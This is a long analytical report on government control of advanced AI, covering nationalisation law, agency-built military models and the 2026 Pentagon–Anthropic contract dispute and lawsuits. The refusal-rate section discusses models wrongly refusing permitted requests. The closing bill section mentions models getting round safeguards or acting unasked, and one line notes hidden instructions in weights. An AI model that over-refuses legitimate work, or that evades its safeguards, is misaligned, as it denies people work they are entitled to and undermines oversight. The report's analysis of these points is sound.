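According to the study, government employees completed 78 per cent of the government-controlled innovations and contractors completed 22 per cent. But the study counted the people on the Manhattan Project as government employees, although most of them worked for universities and companies, so the 78 per cent figure doesn't show whether an agency could do the work itself. About 30 per cent is a reasonable first guess at how often the government ends up in control.

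### Does the state need to take over?

Aschenbrenner's critics pointed out that, by his reasoning, one would also have expected a Manhattan Project for electricity. Armies can't fight without electricity, steel or computers, yet governments buy all of these on the open market. They keep secret only the last few steps, such as the design of a particular bomber. If AI is a similar general-purpose input, an agency can buy it and guard only its own data and software, much as the Pentagon did with the video for Project Maven.

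The two sides disagree about how much an agency has to add to a model before it becomes useful as a weapon. In 2024 the critics had good evidence that it was a lot. GPT-4 alone solved about 2 per cent of the real software problems in one test, but 14 to 23 per cent inside Devin, another company's product that gave it tools and a way of working through a task. Since then developers have trained much more of this ability into the models, which supports Aschenbrenner's side. A superintelligence could presumably carry out the last few steps by itself, so a thief who stole it would have nearly everything needed to use it as a weapon.

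Another objection is that a central project would be slow. Tadepalli's formula for research speed, in which labour counts to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45, gives a rough way to test this:

- Three equal companies that merged perfectly would have three times the labour and three times the computing power of one, and would progress three times as fast.
- If secrecy cost them 30 per cent of their speed, as John Clark guessed in 1999, they would still be 2.1 times as fast as one company.
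- If half the researchers also left, they would be about 1.4 times as fast.
- The project would fall behind a single company only if about three-quarters of the researchers left.

This is probably too favorable to the project. It assumes that a team three times as big wastes no effort, and that rivals who try different approaches gain nothing from competing. Still, if the companies' chips ended up in one place, bureaucracy would have to be very bad to cancel out the advantage. The larger risk is that work might almost stop during the months of merging, moving and vetting.

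Concentration of power is a harder problem. Aschenbrenner wanted superintelligence under a government chain of command because he did not trust chief executives with it. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also worries about leaving such decisions to the heads of a few companies, but points out that the American president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Copying that arrangement would move the decision from several executives to one politician. Harris and Harris warned that a political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history, and wanted several people to approve major decisions. They also wanted the overseers to talk directly to the researchers, since some companies let officials hear only from their policy staff.

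The government might get most of what it wants without taking over any companies. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an essay from March 2025, describes a scenario in which a couple of officials visit each leading company and politely ask to follow its progress. They say that nothing is official yet and that everyone would prefer to keep Congress out of it. Few companies would refuse, since the officials could mention export laws or future contracts. If AGI then looked close, the government could ask for more. The essay leaves open whether this would be good. Fewer independent projects would mean fewer chances of an accident or misuse, but government control could also put power in dangerous hands and make a race with China more hostile.

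Friendly visits would give officials information and some influence, but nowhere near control of half the important decisions. They would also work badly on a company determined to hide something. A government that discovered this late would have to rely on the law.

### What the law allows

The usual tool in these proposals is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which also authorizes DX ratings. The Act lets the government require firms to fill its orders first, pay them to expand production, and demand information from them. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order under the Act that required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

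The Defense Production Act is much better at getting a customer's orders filled first than at changing what the supplier makes. The rules for priority orders generally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. An AI company could argue that this exception covers a version of its model without safeguards, or a model it uses only internally, and a court would probably have to decide. The Act also allowed the president to requisition property until Congress let that power expire in 1953.

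The Supreme Court has limited what a president can seize without Congress. In 1952 President Truman took over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the court ruled six to three that he had no authority to do it. Congress can grant that authority, as it had before President Wilson took control of the railways in 1917. The government ran them for a little over two years before handing them back.

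In the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), the former Pentagon official Beall called nationalisation an extraordinary measure that might become necessary if AGI threatened the constitutional order. Others want it much sooner. The journalist Spencer Ackerman, who distrusts both the companies and the security agencies, argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026) that oligarchs should not own a weapon of mass destruction. After readers took this as a call for a bailout, he wrote *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, in which he suggested giving the owners "$20 and bus fare". But the Fifth Amendment requires fair compensation when the government takes private property. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, so a fair price for that company alone would have been about half the annual defence budget.

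With money and a vote in Congress, the government could get the chips, the buildings and the model weights, but it could not force the researchers to stay, because the Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour. If it seized a company against its staff's wishes, it might own the best model in the world for a few months and then be unable to make the next one. This is a good practical reason to expect contracts and a "voluntary" merger, as Aschenbrenner did.

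The US government had not announced a state-run superintelligence project by early December 2026, and no other government appears to have done so. In February 2025 the president of the European Commission compared a €20 billion plan for AI "gigafactories" to CERN, the European physics laboratory, but the gigafactories are shared computing centres that public and private money would fund. China seems to prefer to supervise its companies closely. Harris and Harris cite reports that DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports, and that prospective investors had to go through the provincial Communist Party first.

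A secret project remains possible, but the intelligence, energy and hardware specialists whom Harris and Harris asked all agreed that a superintelligence project would use too much energy for the United States to hide it from its adversaries. Splitting the machines between several sites would not solve the problem, because the links between the sites would be too easy to attack.

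## Language models that agencies have made themselves, 2023 to 2026

Security agencies in several countries have begun making language models, or at least chatbots, for their own analysts and soldiers. Most of these combine another organisation's model with the agency's own documents and software. The model most likely to have been trained by an agency itself comes from Israel.

### Unit 8200's Arabic model

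Unit 8200 intercepts communications for Israel's military, much as the NSA does for the United States. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a March 2025 investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, describes a large language model that the unit was training on intercepted conversations between Palestinians. Three security sources confirmed the project. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an officer who said he led it, had talked about it at a conference in Tel Aviv in 2024, but few people noticed.

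After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Unit 8200 first asked OpenAI for direct access to the model behind it, so that the unit could run the model on its own offline network. OpenAI refused. The models of the time also handled only the formal Arabic of newspapers and speeches, while the people the unit listened to spoke dialects that are rarely written online. The unit had huge quantities of recorded dialect. Even calls with no intelligence value, such as one saying that somebody is waiting outside a school, help a model learn how people talk. One source put the training data at 100 billion words of Arabic.

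The team made little progress until October 2023, when the war in Gaza brought reservists into the army. Some built language models at Google, Meta and Microsoft, and others worked for AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer of such models. A security source said they brought knowledge previously "accessible only to a very exclusive group of companies worldwide". Reservists are soldiers while they serve, so this counts as in-house work, but their skills came from industry. No American agency can call up AI engineers like this. The nearest equivalent is a group of only four current and former executives of Palantir, Meta and OpenAI, whom the US Army made part-time lieutenant colonels in June 2025 to advise it.

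The investigation did not establish how large the model was, or whether the unit trained it from scratch or started from an open-weight model. For a rough estimate of the computing involved, suppose the model has 70 billion parameters and 100 billion Arabic words make 200 billion tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so one pass through the data takes 6 × 70 billion × 200 billion, or 8.4 × 10^22 operations. A hundred chips like those in xAI's Colossus would finish in about 24 days. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, a limit about 1,200 times as high as this estimate.

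An agency with unusual data can therefore train a useful model on modest machines. Outsiders don't know how useful this one is. The unit was still training it in the second half of 2024, and the sources could not say whether anyone was using it. Meanwhile the Israeli army had started using OpenAI's models after all, through Microsoft's cloud. Buying carried the risk that the supplier would withdraw its services. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

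### Starting from somebody else's weights

An agency that needs only a common language can avoid nearly all of this work. It downloads an open-weight model and copies it to a machine with no outside connection. It can then fine-tune the model on examples from its own files, such as questions paired with good answers. Alternatively, it can leave the weights unchanged and attach a search engine, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. When a soldier asks a question, the software finds relevant passages in the agency's documents, adds them to the question, and instructs the model to answer from them.

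The Israeli army's chatbot Genie works by retrieval. According to Wullman's *Like ChatGPT, only secret*, a small team combined open models with the army's operational records so that a commander could ask, for example, which unit first raided a certain hospital. Wullman writes that training a military-grade model typically costs billions. That figure is right for a frontier model but, on the estimate above, far too high for one like Unit 8200's. Talent may have mattered as much as money, since only about 15 top AI specialists join the Israeli army each year and several units compete for them. Genie began as a trial version, but Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives* describes the army using it during a later war with Iran.

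ChatBIT, a Chinese military chatbot, is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 13B, a model with 13 billion parameters that Meta had published. Six researchers from three institutions described it in a paper, according to a Reuters report in The Japan Times (2024). Two of the institutions are under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's armed forces. The researchers trained the model on 100,000 records of military dialogue, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no way to enforce that against the Chinese army.

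Fine-tuning on this scale costs almost nothing. If each record contained 500 tokens, one pass through all of them would take 3.9 × 10^18 operations, which a single modern chip, rented for perhaps $10, would finish in under three hours. Training the original model on two trillion tokens took Meta about 40,000 times as many operations. The Chinese team's main expense was probably collecting and cleaning the records.

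The result was probably modest too. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* repeats a claim that ChatBIT reached about 90 per cent of GPT-4's performance, but the researchers did not explain how they measured this. A small model can do well on a narrow set of questions that resemble its training data. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records was very little and that she doubted the team had achieved much. There is no public evidence that ChatBIT entered service.

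### American chatbots with military names

The US Air Force launched NIPRGPT, named after the military's unclassified network, in June 2024. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped to make it, called it an "experimental bridge" for use while industry's products matured. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) describes a platform with retrieval that gives staff access to language models brought in under federal purchasing rules. So the Air Force made the platform but not the models. It shut NIPRGPT down on 31 December 2025 to make way for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon-wide service that runs on commercial models. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*, a spokesperson called it a "pathfinder".

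The Army's AI Integration Center began work on CamoGPT the same year. "Our team does not train LLMs," Aidan Doyle, a data engineer on the project, said in the U.S. Army's *ARMY INTELLIGENCE*. The team hosted open models from Meta, Google and Mistral, a French company. Three service members and five contractors did the work, but DefenseScoop (2026) reported that thousands of people were using CamoGPT every day by early 2026.

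Doyle's team wanted a model that could handle the Army's acronyms and doctrine, and it relied on a company even for fine-tuning, the cheapest kind of training. Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate* describes the result, EdgeRunner-Camo, an open-weight model that the start-up EdgeRunner AI fine-tuned on Army data, including data from CamoGPT. It can run on a machine with no network connection.

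The CIA's tool, Osiris, came from the division that studies public and commercially available information. ExecutiveGov noted that the agency gave few details when the division's director, Randy Nixon, announced the tool in 2023. Nixon later complained that reporters had focused on the chat feature, which was still in testing, and missed the translation and summarising, according to Poulson's *Head of CIA OSINT emphasizes centrality of Twitter and Telegram surveillance*.

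Fortune (2024) reported that, by May 2024, thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies were using Osiris to write annotated summaries of unclassified material. The article calls Osiris "CIA-developed", but Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's chief technology officer, said that it used several models from commercial providers, which he would not name. The CIA therefore seems to have developed the rest of the system but not the language models.

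### The replacements for Claude

In March 2026, after the Trump administration declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, news reports suggested that the Pentagon would make its own language models. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that the department was working "to develop alternatives", citing Cameron Stanley, its chief AI officer. heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* reported that Stanley said work on the models had begun.

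Stanley was almost certainly talking about installing models that companies had already trained, and there is no good evidence that the Pentagon trained one of its own. He spoke of putting "multiple LLMs" into "government-owned environments", meaning the government's own computer networks, and connecting a model to a classified network takes plenty of engineering. Curry (2026), in *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute*, names OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok as the candidates. Six months later the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off Anthropic's models, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, and the replacements that officials praised were ChatGPT and Grok.

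The Decoder summarises a March 2026 report that the Pentagon wanted to go beyond installing AI companies' models and let the companies train military versions on classified data, inside secure facilities. Until then, models could read secret documents to answer a question but could not be trained on them. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would need security clearances to see it. Ownership of the weights would matter just as much, because a model trained on surveillance reports may repeat parts of them to anyone who can use it.

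### How close any of them came to the frontier

| Tool | What the agency's people did | What came from outside | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 8200's Arabic model | Collected the data and trained the model | Expertise, through reservists from AI companies | In-house building, or adaptation if it began from an open model |
| ChatBIT | Fine-tuned the model | Llama 2 13B | Adaptation |
| Genie | Built the retrieval software | Open models | Adaptation |
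| CamoGPT | Hosted the models and wrote software, with contractors | Open models | Adaptation |
| NIPRGPT | Ran the platform | Models acquired under purchasing rules | Adaptation, with little sign of changes to the models |
| Osiris | Developed the tool around the models | Commercial models | Between adaptation and a plain licence |
| Replacements for Claude | Installed them | ChatGPT and Grok | Plain licence |

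ChatGPT and Grok are the only frontier models in the table, and companies trained both. Of the others, only Unit 8200's might count as a large model that an agency trained from scratch. A government body outside the military and intelligence services has come much closer to the frontier. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a research organisation owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, which it had trained from scratch on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the same rule of six operations, the training took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, 45 times the estimate for Unit 8200's model. When Falcon came out, it was the most capable open model on a popular ranking, with abilities somewhere between those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

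So in 2023 a state institute could get within about a year of the leaders. But it rented its chips from Amazon, and several of the main engineers behind the earlier Falcon models worked for LightOn, a French start-up. Abu Dhabi could also hire foreigners and publish its work, which a signals-intelligence agency would find much harder.

### The limit that open models set

An agency that adapts an open model will end up with one only about as good as the best open model available. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, and in 2025 that the average gap had shrunk to about three months. In late 2026 the best open models are Chinese and still some months behind. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so the real gap is wider than the gap between released models. The agency's own fine-tuning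 and security checks add further delay.

Fine-tuning can teach a model the Army's acronyms or a Palestinian dialect, and the result may well beat a frontier model on those subjects. It does not close the gap in general reasoning, which depends more on the reinforcement learning methods that companies try to keep secret.

American agencies also face the difficulty that China, their main rival, makes the best open models. The Air Force says that NIPRGPT never loaded a model from a "nation state actor". This caution is sensible because nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule out a hidden instruction. US Cyber Command's chief AI officer, however, told Axios that the command was building systems that could run any model, in case operators wanted one made in China (*How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, 2026).

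The Pentagon and the Department of Energy have been looking for American open models. TechSpot interprets the Pentagon's agreements with Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI as a move towards models that the Pentagon can inspect and modify. Palantir plans to use Nvidia's open Nemotron models to make what Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments* calls "custom frontier-quality models" for the government, though Nvidia has a commercial interest in describing them that way. Reflection is to supply the Department of Energy with models that the department can customise. As of May 2026, Reflection had not yet released a public frontier open-weight model, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

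A delay of some months hardly matters to an analyst who wants a summary of foreign news, but it matters a great deal if AI is the "first come, first win" race that Anders Sandberg described in 2003. An agency that builds on published models cannot come first. If progress is gradual, the agency could still get a superintelligence a little late, but only if somebody published one. A developer, or the Chinese government, might well decide that such a model was too valuable or too dangerous to publish.

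### What secrecy could hide

In an interview published by Fortune (2024), Mulchandani agreed only that Osiris was "the only one we have disclosed publicly", so the CIA may have others. +972 Magazine reports, without giving details, that British intelligence agencies are also developing language models. The Pentagon has become less open too. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts want its AI office, which now has "Super Intelligence" in its name, to share as much with the public as it used to.

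Agencies can hide small models much more easily than large ones. At Colossus's rate of about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the hundred chips in the estimate for Unit 8200 would draw 150 kilowatts, which an agency could supply in an ordinary office building. Agencies have probably made more models of this size than outsiders know about.

Training a frontier model normally requires a machine too large to hide, but the US government could in theory train one on the El Capitan supercomputer in about two months. An outsider could not tell from the machine's electricity use whether it was simulating a warhead or training a language model. There is no evidence that anyone has used it for secret training, and a run that long would displace the work the government bought it for. The government would also have to hire experienced people from AI companies, whose colleagues would notice them leaving.

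## The Pentagon's contracts and its break with Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic" AI for national security (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Agentic AI works through a task in many steps instead of answering one question at a time. The Pentagon did not name the missions, though it had previously mentioned intelligence analysis and logistics.

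These sums were small for the suppliers. Anthropic's contract ran for two years, and by the third quarter of 2026 the company was spending $200 million on computing about every two days. The Pentagon could not expect to steer any supplier's research with contracts of that size.

Most military staff use commercial models through GenAI.mil, a portal that the Pentagon launched in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It started with Google's Gemini, and ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The portal had almost 1.7 million users in early July, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. That is a little over half of those eligible, though the count may include people who logged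 in only once. The portal handles sensitive but unclassified material, and staff use it for tasks such as planning documents and travel forms.

The Pentagon had contracts with four companies, but for classified work it relied on only one model, Anthropic's Claude. The military started using Claude in 2024, and Mathews (2026) describes Palantir, which had built Claude into the Maven Smart System, as the main channel. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, later told reporters that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", and that this was a mistake whether or not there was a dispute with Anthropic (Vincent, September 2026).

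### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

The fullest account of the negotiations is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Most of the facts in it are undisputed.

Anthropic protects the public version of Claude in three ways. It trains the model to behave well, runs separate software that can spot and block harmful requests, and makes customers agree to a usage policy. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, which had weaker protections. Its monitoring software only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see. Its usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic had no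 technical way to enforce that policy and could not directly see what the military was doing with the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon said Anthropic would have to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language from early December until 4 March.

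Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human supervision, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, agencies can buy location records from data brokers. No agency has enough analysts to turn millions of these records into a file on every citizen, but an AI might do it cheaply.

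The Pentagon argued that elected officials and the law already limit the military, and that a supplier should not add limits of its own. Michael, quoted by Toh and Mullins, said the lesson was that nobody could put the military's rules "in the hands of one private company". Amodei publicly agreed that the government makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

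So the disagreement was about uses that are legal, or might become legal, but that Anthropic thought wrong or unsafe. For instance, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons is its own directive, which a defense secretary can rewrite, so "all lawful uses" could come to cover more than it did when the company signed. The Pentagon also had a reasonable worry that "mass surveillance" is not precisely defined, and that an officer might have to guess during an operation whether a supplier's lawyers would think the term applied.

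### Threats and a blacklist

In a memo on 9 January 2026, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. One subsection of the memo was titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said his other vendors had never raised them.

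He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and everyone who worked with the Pentagon, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats seem inconsistent, since using the Act would have meant treating a company he was calling a danger to national security as essential to it.

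Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business. On 3 March Hegseth formally found the company to be a supply chain risk. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

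Until then the government had shown no sign that it considered Anthropic a risk. The Pentagon's security agency had vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work, with the usage restrictions already in place. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth could have let the contract end, and nobody in the later court cases disputed his right to choose a different vendor.

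### Two laws and two opposite rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two different laws.

| Law | Court | First ruling | Main ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A military purchasing law, section 3252 of title 10 | Federal district court in northern California | 26 March, for Anthropic | 27 August, for Anthropic on nearly every claim |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit | 8 April, refused to suspend the ban | 25 September, for the Pentagon by two votes to one |

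Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole written case was a four-page memo by Michael, which came after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. The memo relied on the possibility that Anthropic had a back door into models the military had already installed. The government later conceded that Anthropic had no such access, and that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. It then based its case on "trust", arguing that a company so hostile in the press might tamper with its models.

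Lin thought the government's own behaviour contradicted this. After the ban, the Pentagon kept negotiating and told Anthropic "we are very close here". She called the measures "illegal and baseless".

The appeals court considered a narrower question under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding that Claude in its systems was a risk of the kind the 2018 Act covers. They considered it the secretary's job to weigh the risks of a new technology. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In April the same three judges had refused to suspend the ban during a war. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes their description of the harm to Anthropic as "relatively contained". Anthropic had told them that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of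 dollars.

The trust argument is stronger than Lin allows, at least in general. A customer that cannot check a model's weights for hidden behaviour has to trust its developer far more than it has to trust a lorry maker. But the Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months after declaring the company a risk. Officials who really feared sabotage would have stopped using Claude sooner, although they may have had nothing to replace it with.

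Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but do not let it forbid contractors to use Claude for unrelated work. This may change, because on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

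Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling exposes any American company to punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Other technology companies have similar worries, and a trade association warned in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what could count as a supply chain risk. The association has an interest in saying so, but the problem is a practical one for a state that buys its AI. If companies that sell to the military can be blacklisted over a dispute about terms, some will charge more and others will decline to sell.

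### Getting Claude out

In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, Ma (2026) reports Michael's account of how defence leaders realised that Anthropic had become indispensable and that they might lose access to it. Palantir also depended on Anthropic. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, said on 12 March that "our products are integrated with Anthropic" and that he expected to add other models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026).

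To replace a model inside a system like Maven, engineers have to install the new one on a classified network and retest every tool built around the old model's behavior, because two models often respond differently to the same instructions.

The Pentagon seems to have narrowly missed its own 180-day deadline, which ran out on 2 September. On 10 September, about a tenth of the classified work still had to move. Michael said that day that Palantir's part had moved months earlier and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

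The Pentagon had probably finished replacing Claude, or very nearly, by the middle of October, though it does not appear to have announced this. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television on 11 October that Claude had "already been replaced", with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Two weeks later Toh and Mullins wrote that it was far from clear that the military had ended its reliance on Anthropic's technology, but the reports they link to about difficulties removing Claude date from March, before Michael's and Sankar's statements.

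Claims that nobody noticed the difference deserve more doubt, partly because Sankar was selling the replacement. Michael, who had pushed for the change, said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. But an official told Vincent anonymously that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer did as much as four hours on government systems. The official was mostly complaining about GenAI.mil, which did not let them build agents or connect the AI to an email inbox, and was only partly comparing models.

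Replacing Claude took six or seven months. Several competitors wanted the business, and the Pentagon was under orders to hurry. Anthropic could not have switched off the copies the military already had, so its leverage came from its control over new versions and support. Going without any such model would have been much harder than replacing Claude. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person could now do it in four hours. At 40 hours a week, that is a drop from 4,000 hours of work to four. Even if Sankar, as a salesman, overstated the saving tenfold, a headquarters that has reorganised around such a tool can't easily go back to working without it.

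### The NSA and Mythos

People on the mailing lists of 2000 thought the NSA might secretly have the best AI in the world. According to press reports in 2026, the agency also used Anthropic's Mythos models and then lost access to them. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so it would have been using a product from a company that its own department had declared a risk. Lin's August order makes these reports more plausible, since she noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos "in an array of sensitive contexts".

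An agency with an equally good model of its own would have had less reason to deal with a blacklisted supplier. The NSA would still have had some reason, because part of its job is to defend American networks, and it would want to know what a model in other people's hands could do, however good its own was. The episode is therefore evidence against a large secret lead at the NSA, but it doesn't rule one out.

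Its loss of access is more relevant to buying, because it shows that an agency that rents its best tool can lose it through a dispute it had no part in. GCHQ would have kept Cocks's method in 1973 even if its mathematicians had fallen out with their suppliers, because Cocks worked for GCHQ and had written the method down.

### Models that seldom refuse

On 8 September 2026 The Intercept reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates", the share of requests that a model declines to carry out. Anthropic had rejected a different demand, in a dispute over a contract that bound officers by their promises but did not affect how the model responded. A low refusal rate requires changing the model or choosing one that already complies.

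Government agencies can have innocent reasons to want a model that refuses fewer requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its requests, presumably because a question about a dangerous germ looks much the same whoever asks it. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem. An army has many more such requests, since much of what it does would look alarming coming from a member of the public.

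Refusals also cause more trouble when a model works in many steps. If an agent needs 100 steps to finish a task and has a 1 per cent chance of refusing at each, it will finish without a refusal only 37 per cent of the time, because 0.99 to the power 100 is 0.37. If the chance of refusing at each step is 0.1 per cent, it will finish without a refusal 90 per cent of the time.

However, the refusal rate does not distinguish mistaken refusals from correct ones. Out of 10,000 requests, a model might refuse 100, of which 98 are harmless and two are orders to do something plainly illegal. If engineers reduce the total to five, the customer will be pleased, but the new figure won't show whether the model would still refuse those two. American soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders. To preserve a similar safeguard in a model, the supplier would have to test its responses to such orders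 separately, and the Pentagon would have to want those tests.

The request for fewer refusals fits Yudkowsky's fear in "Military Friendly AI" that commanders would want a docile tool, but he was thinking of an AI that had worked out its own moral objections and might be right when its makers were wrong. Today's models refuse mainly because a company trained them to, so an officer who asks for fewer refusals is mostly asking to replace the company's judgement with the military's. If later models do develop judgement worth having, training them to meet a purchasing requirement written for today's mistaken refusals would tend to remove it.

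So far the Pentagon has sought obedience through its contract terms rather than by building its own AI, and most suppliers have agreed to those terms.

### More suppliers, more reporting or more expertise

The Pentagon responded to the dispute by buying from more companies. In May 2026 it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Michael reasoned that the leading model changes every month or so, and that a military tied to one company might be left with a model that had fallen behind.

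This protects the Pentagon well against one company's refusal. If each of three suppliers had a one-in-five chance of rejecting some demand, and they decided independently, the chance of all three rejecting it would be less than 1 per cent. But they might not decide independently, because their researchers know one another and hold similar views. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Michael's point about the changing lead also applies to the ban, because whenever Anthropic has the best model, the American military cannot use it.

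Adding suppliers also does nothing to help the Pentagon understand what it is buying. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill in October that tries to deal with this. It would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, and they would have to report:

- how they secure their models, and who has access to the weights
- the theft of weights and similar incidents, within 72 hours of discovering them
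- serious weaknesses or worrying behaviour in a model, within seven days of finding that the problem is material
- past cases in which a model got round its safeguards or acted without being asked.

Each company would have to certify at least every 90 days that what it had told the Pentagon was still accurate and complete. The defense secretary would have 180 days to write the detailed rules.

The bill sensibly uses the military's position as a customer to get information that no general law yet requires. Somebody at the Pentagon would have to read these reports and know which ones to worry about. An official who has never seen a model trained could do little with a report that one behaved strangely in training. The bill gives the Pentagon no right to the weights and no part in developing the models.

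Toh and Mullins go further. They want the government to rebuild its capacity to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of its AI, and to accept that this will be inefficient and expensive at first. They blame the Pentagon's dependence on a shift that began in the 1970s, when the government started outsourcing technology development and lost much of its own ability to produce weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases. After the Cold War the defence industry shrank to a few dominant firms, and the promised savings did not appear.

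They expect the Pentagon to keep buying commercial technology and do not propose that it train its own frontier model. Their priority is the data systems that feed the models. This is a good choice because agencies have data that the companies lack, such as the drone video used for Project Maven. If the Pentagon had owned the software that connects its data to a language model, it could probably have replaced Claude faster and with less help from Palantir, but it would still have needed another company's model.

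Their proposal would also run into the pay limits that keep AI specialists out of government, though it needs far fewer of them. Judging and connecting models takes perhaps a few hundred good engineers, and they don't have to be the few people Meta and OpenAI compete to hire. It's the most realistic of the proposals for in-house work, partly because the agencies would do so little of the work themselves.

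### The White House Accord

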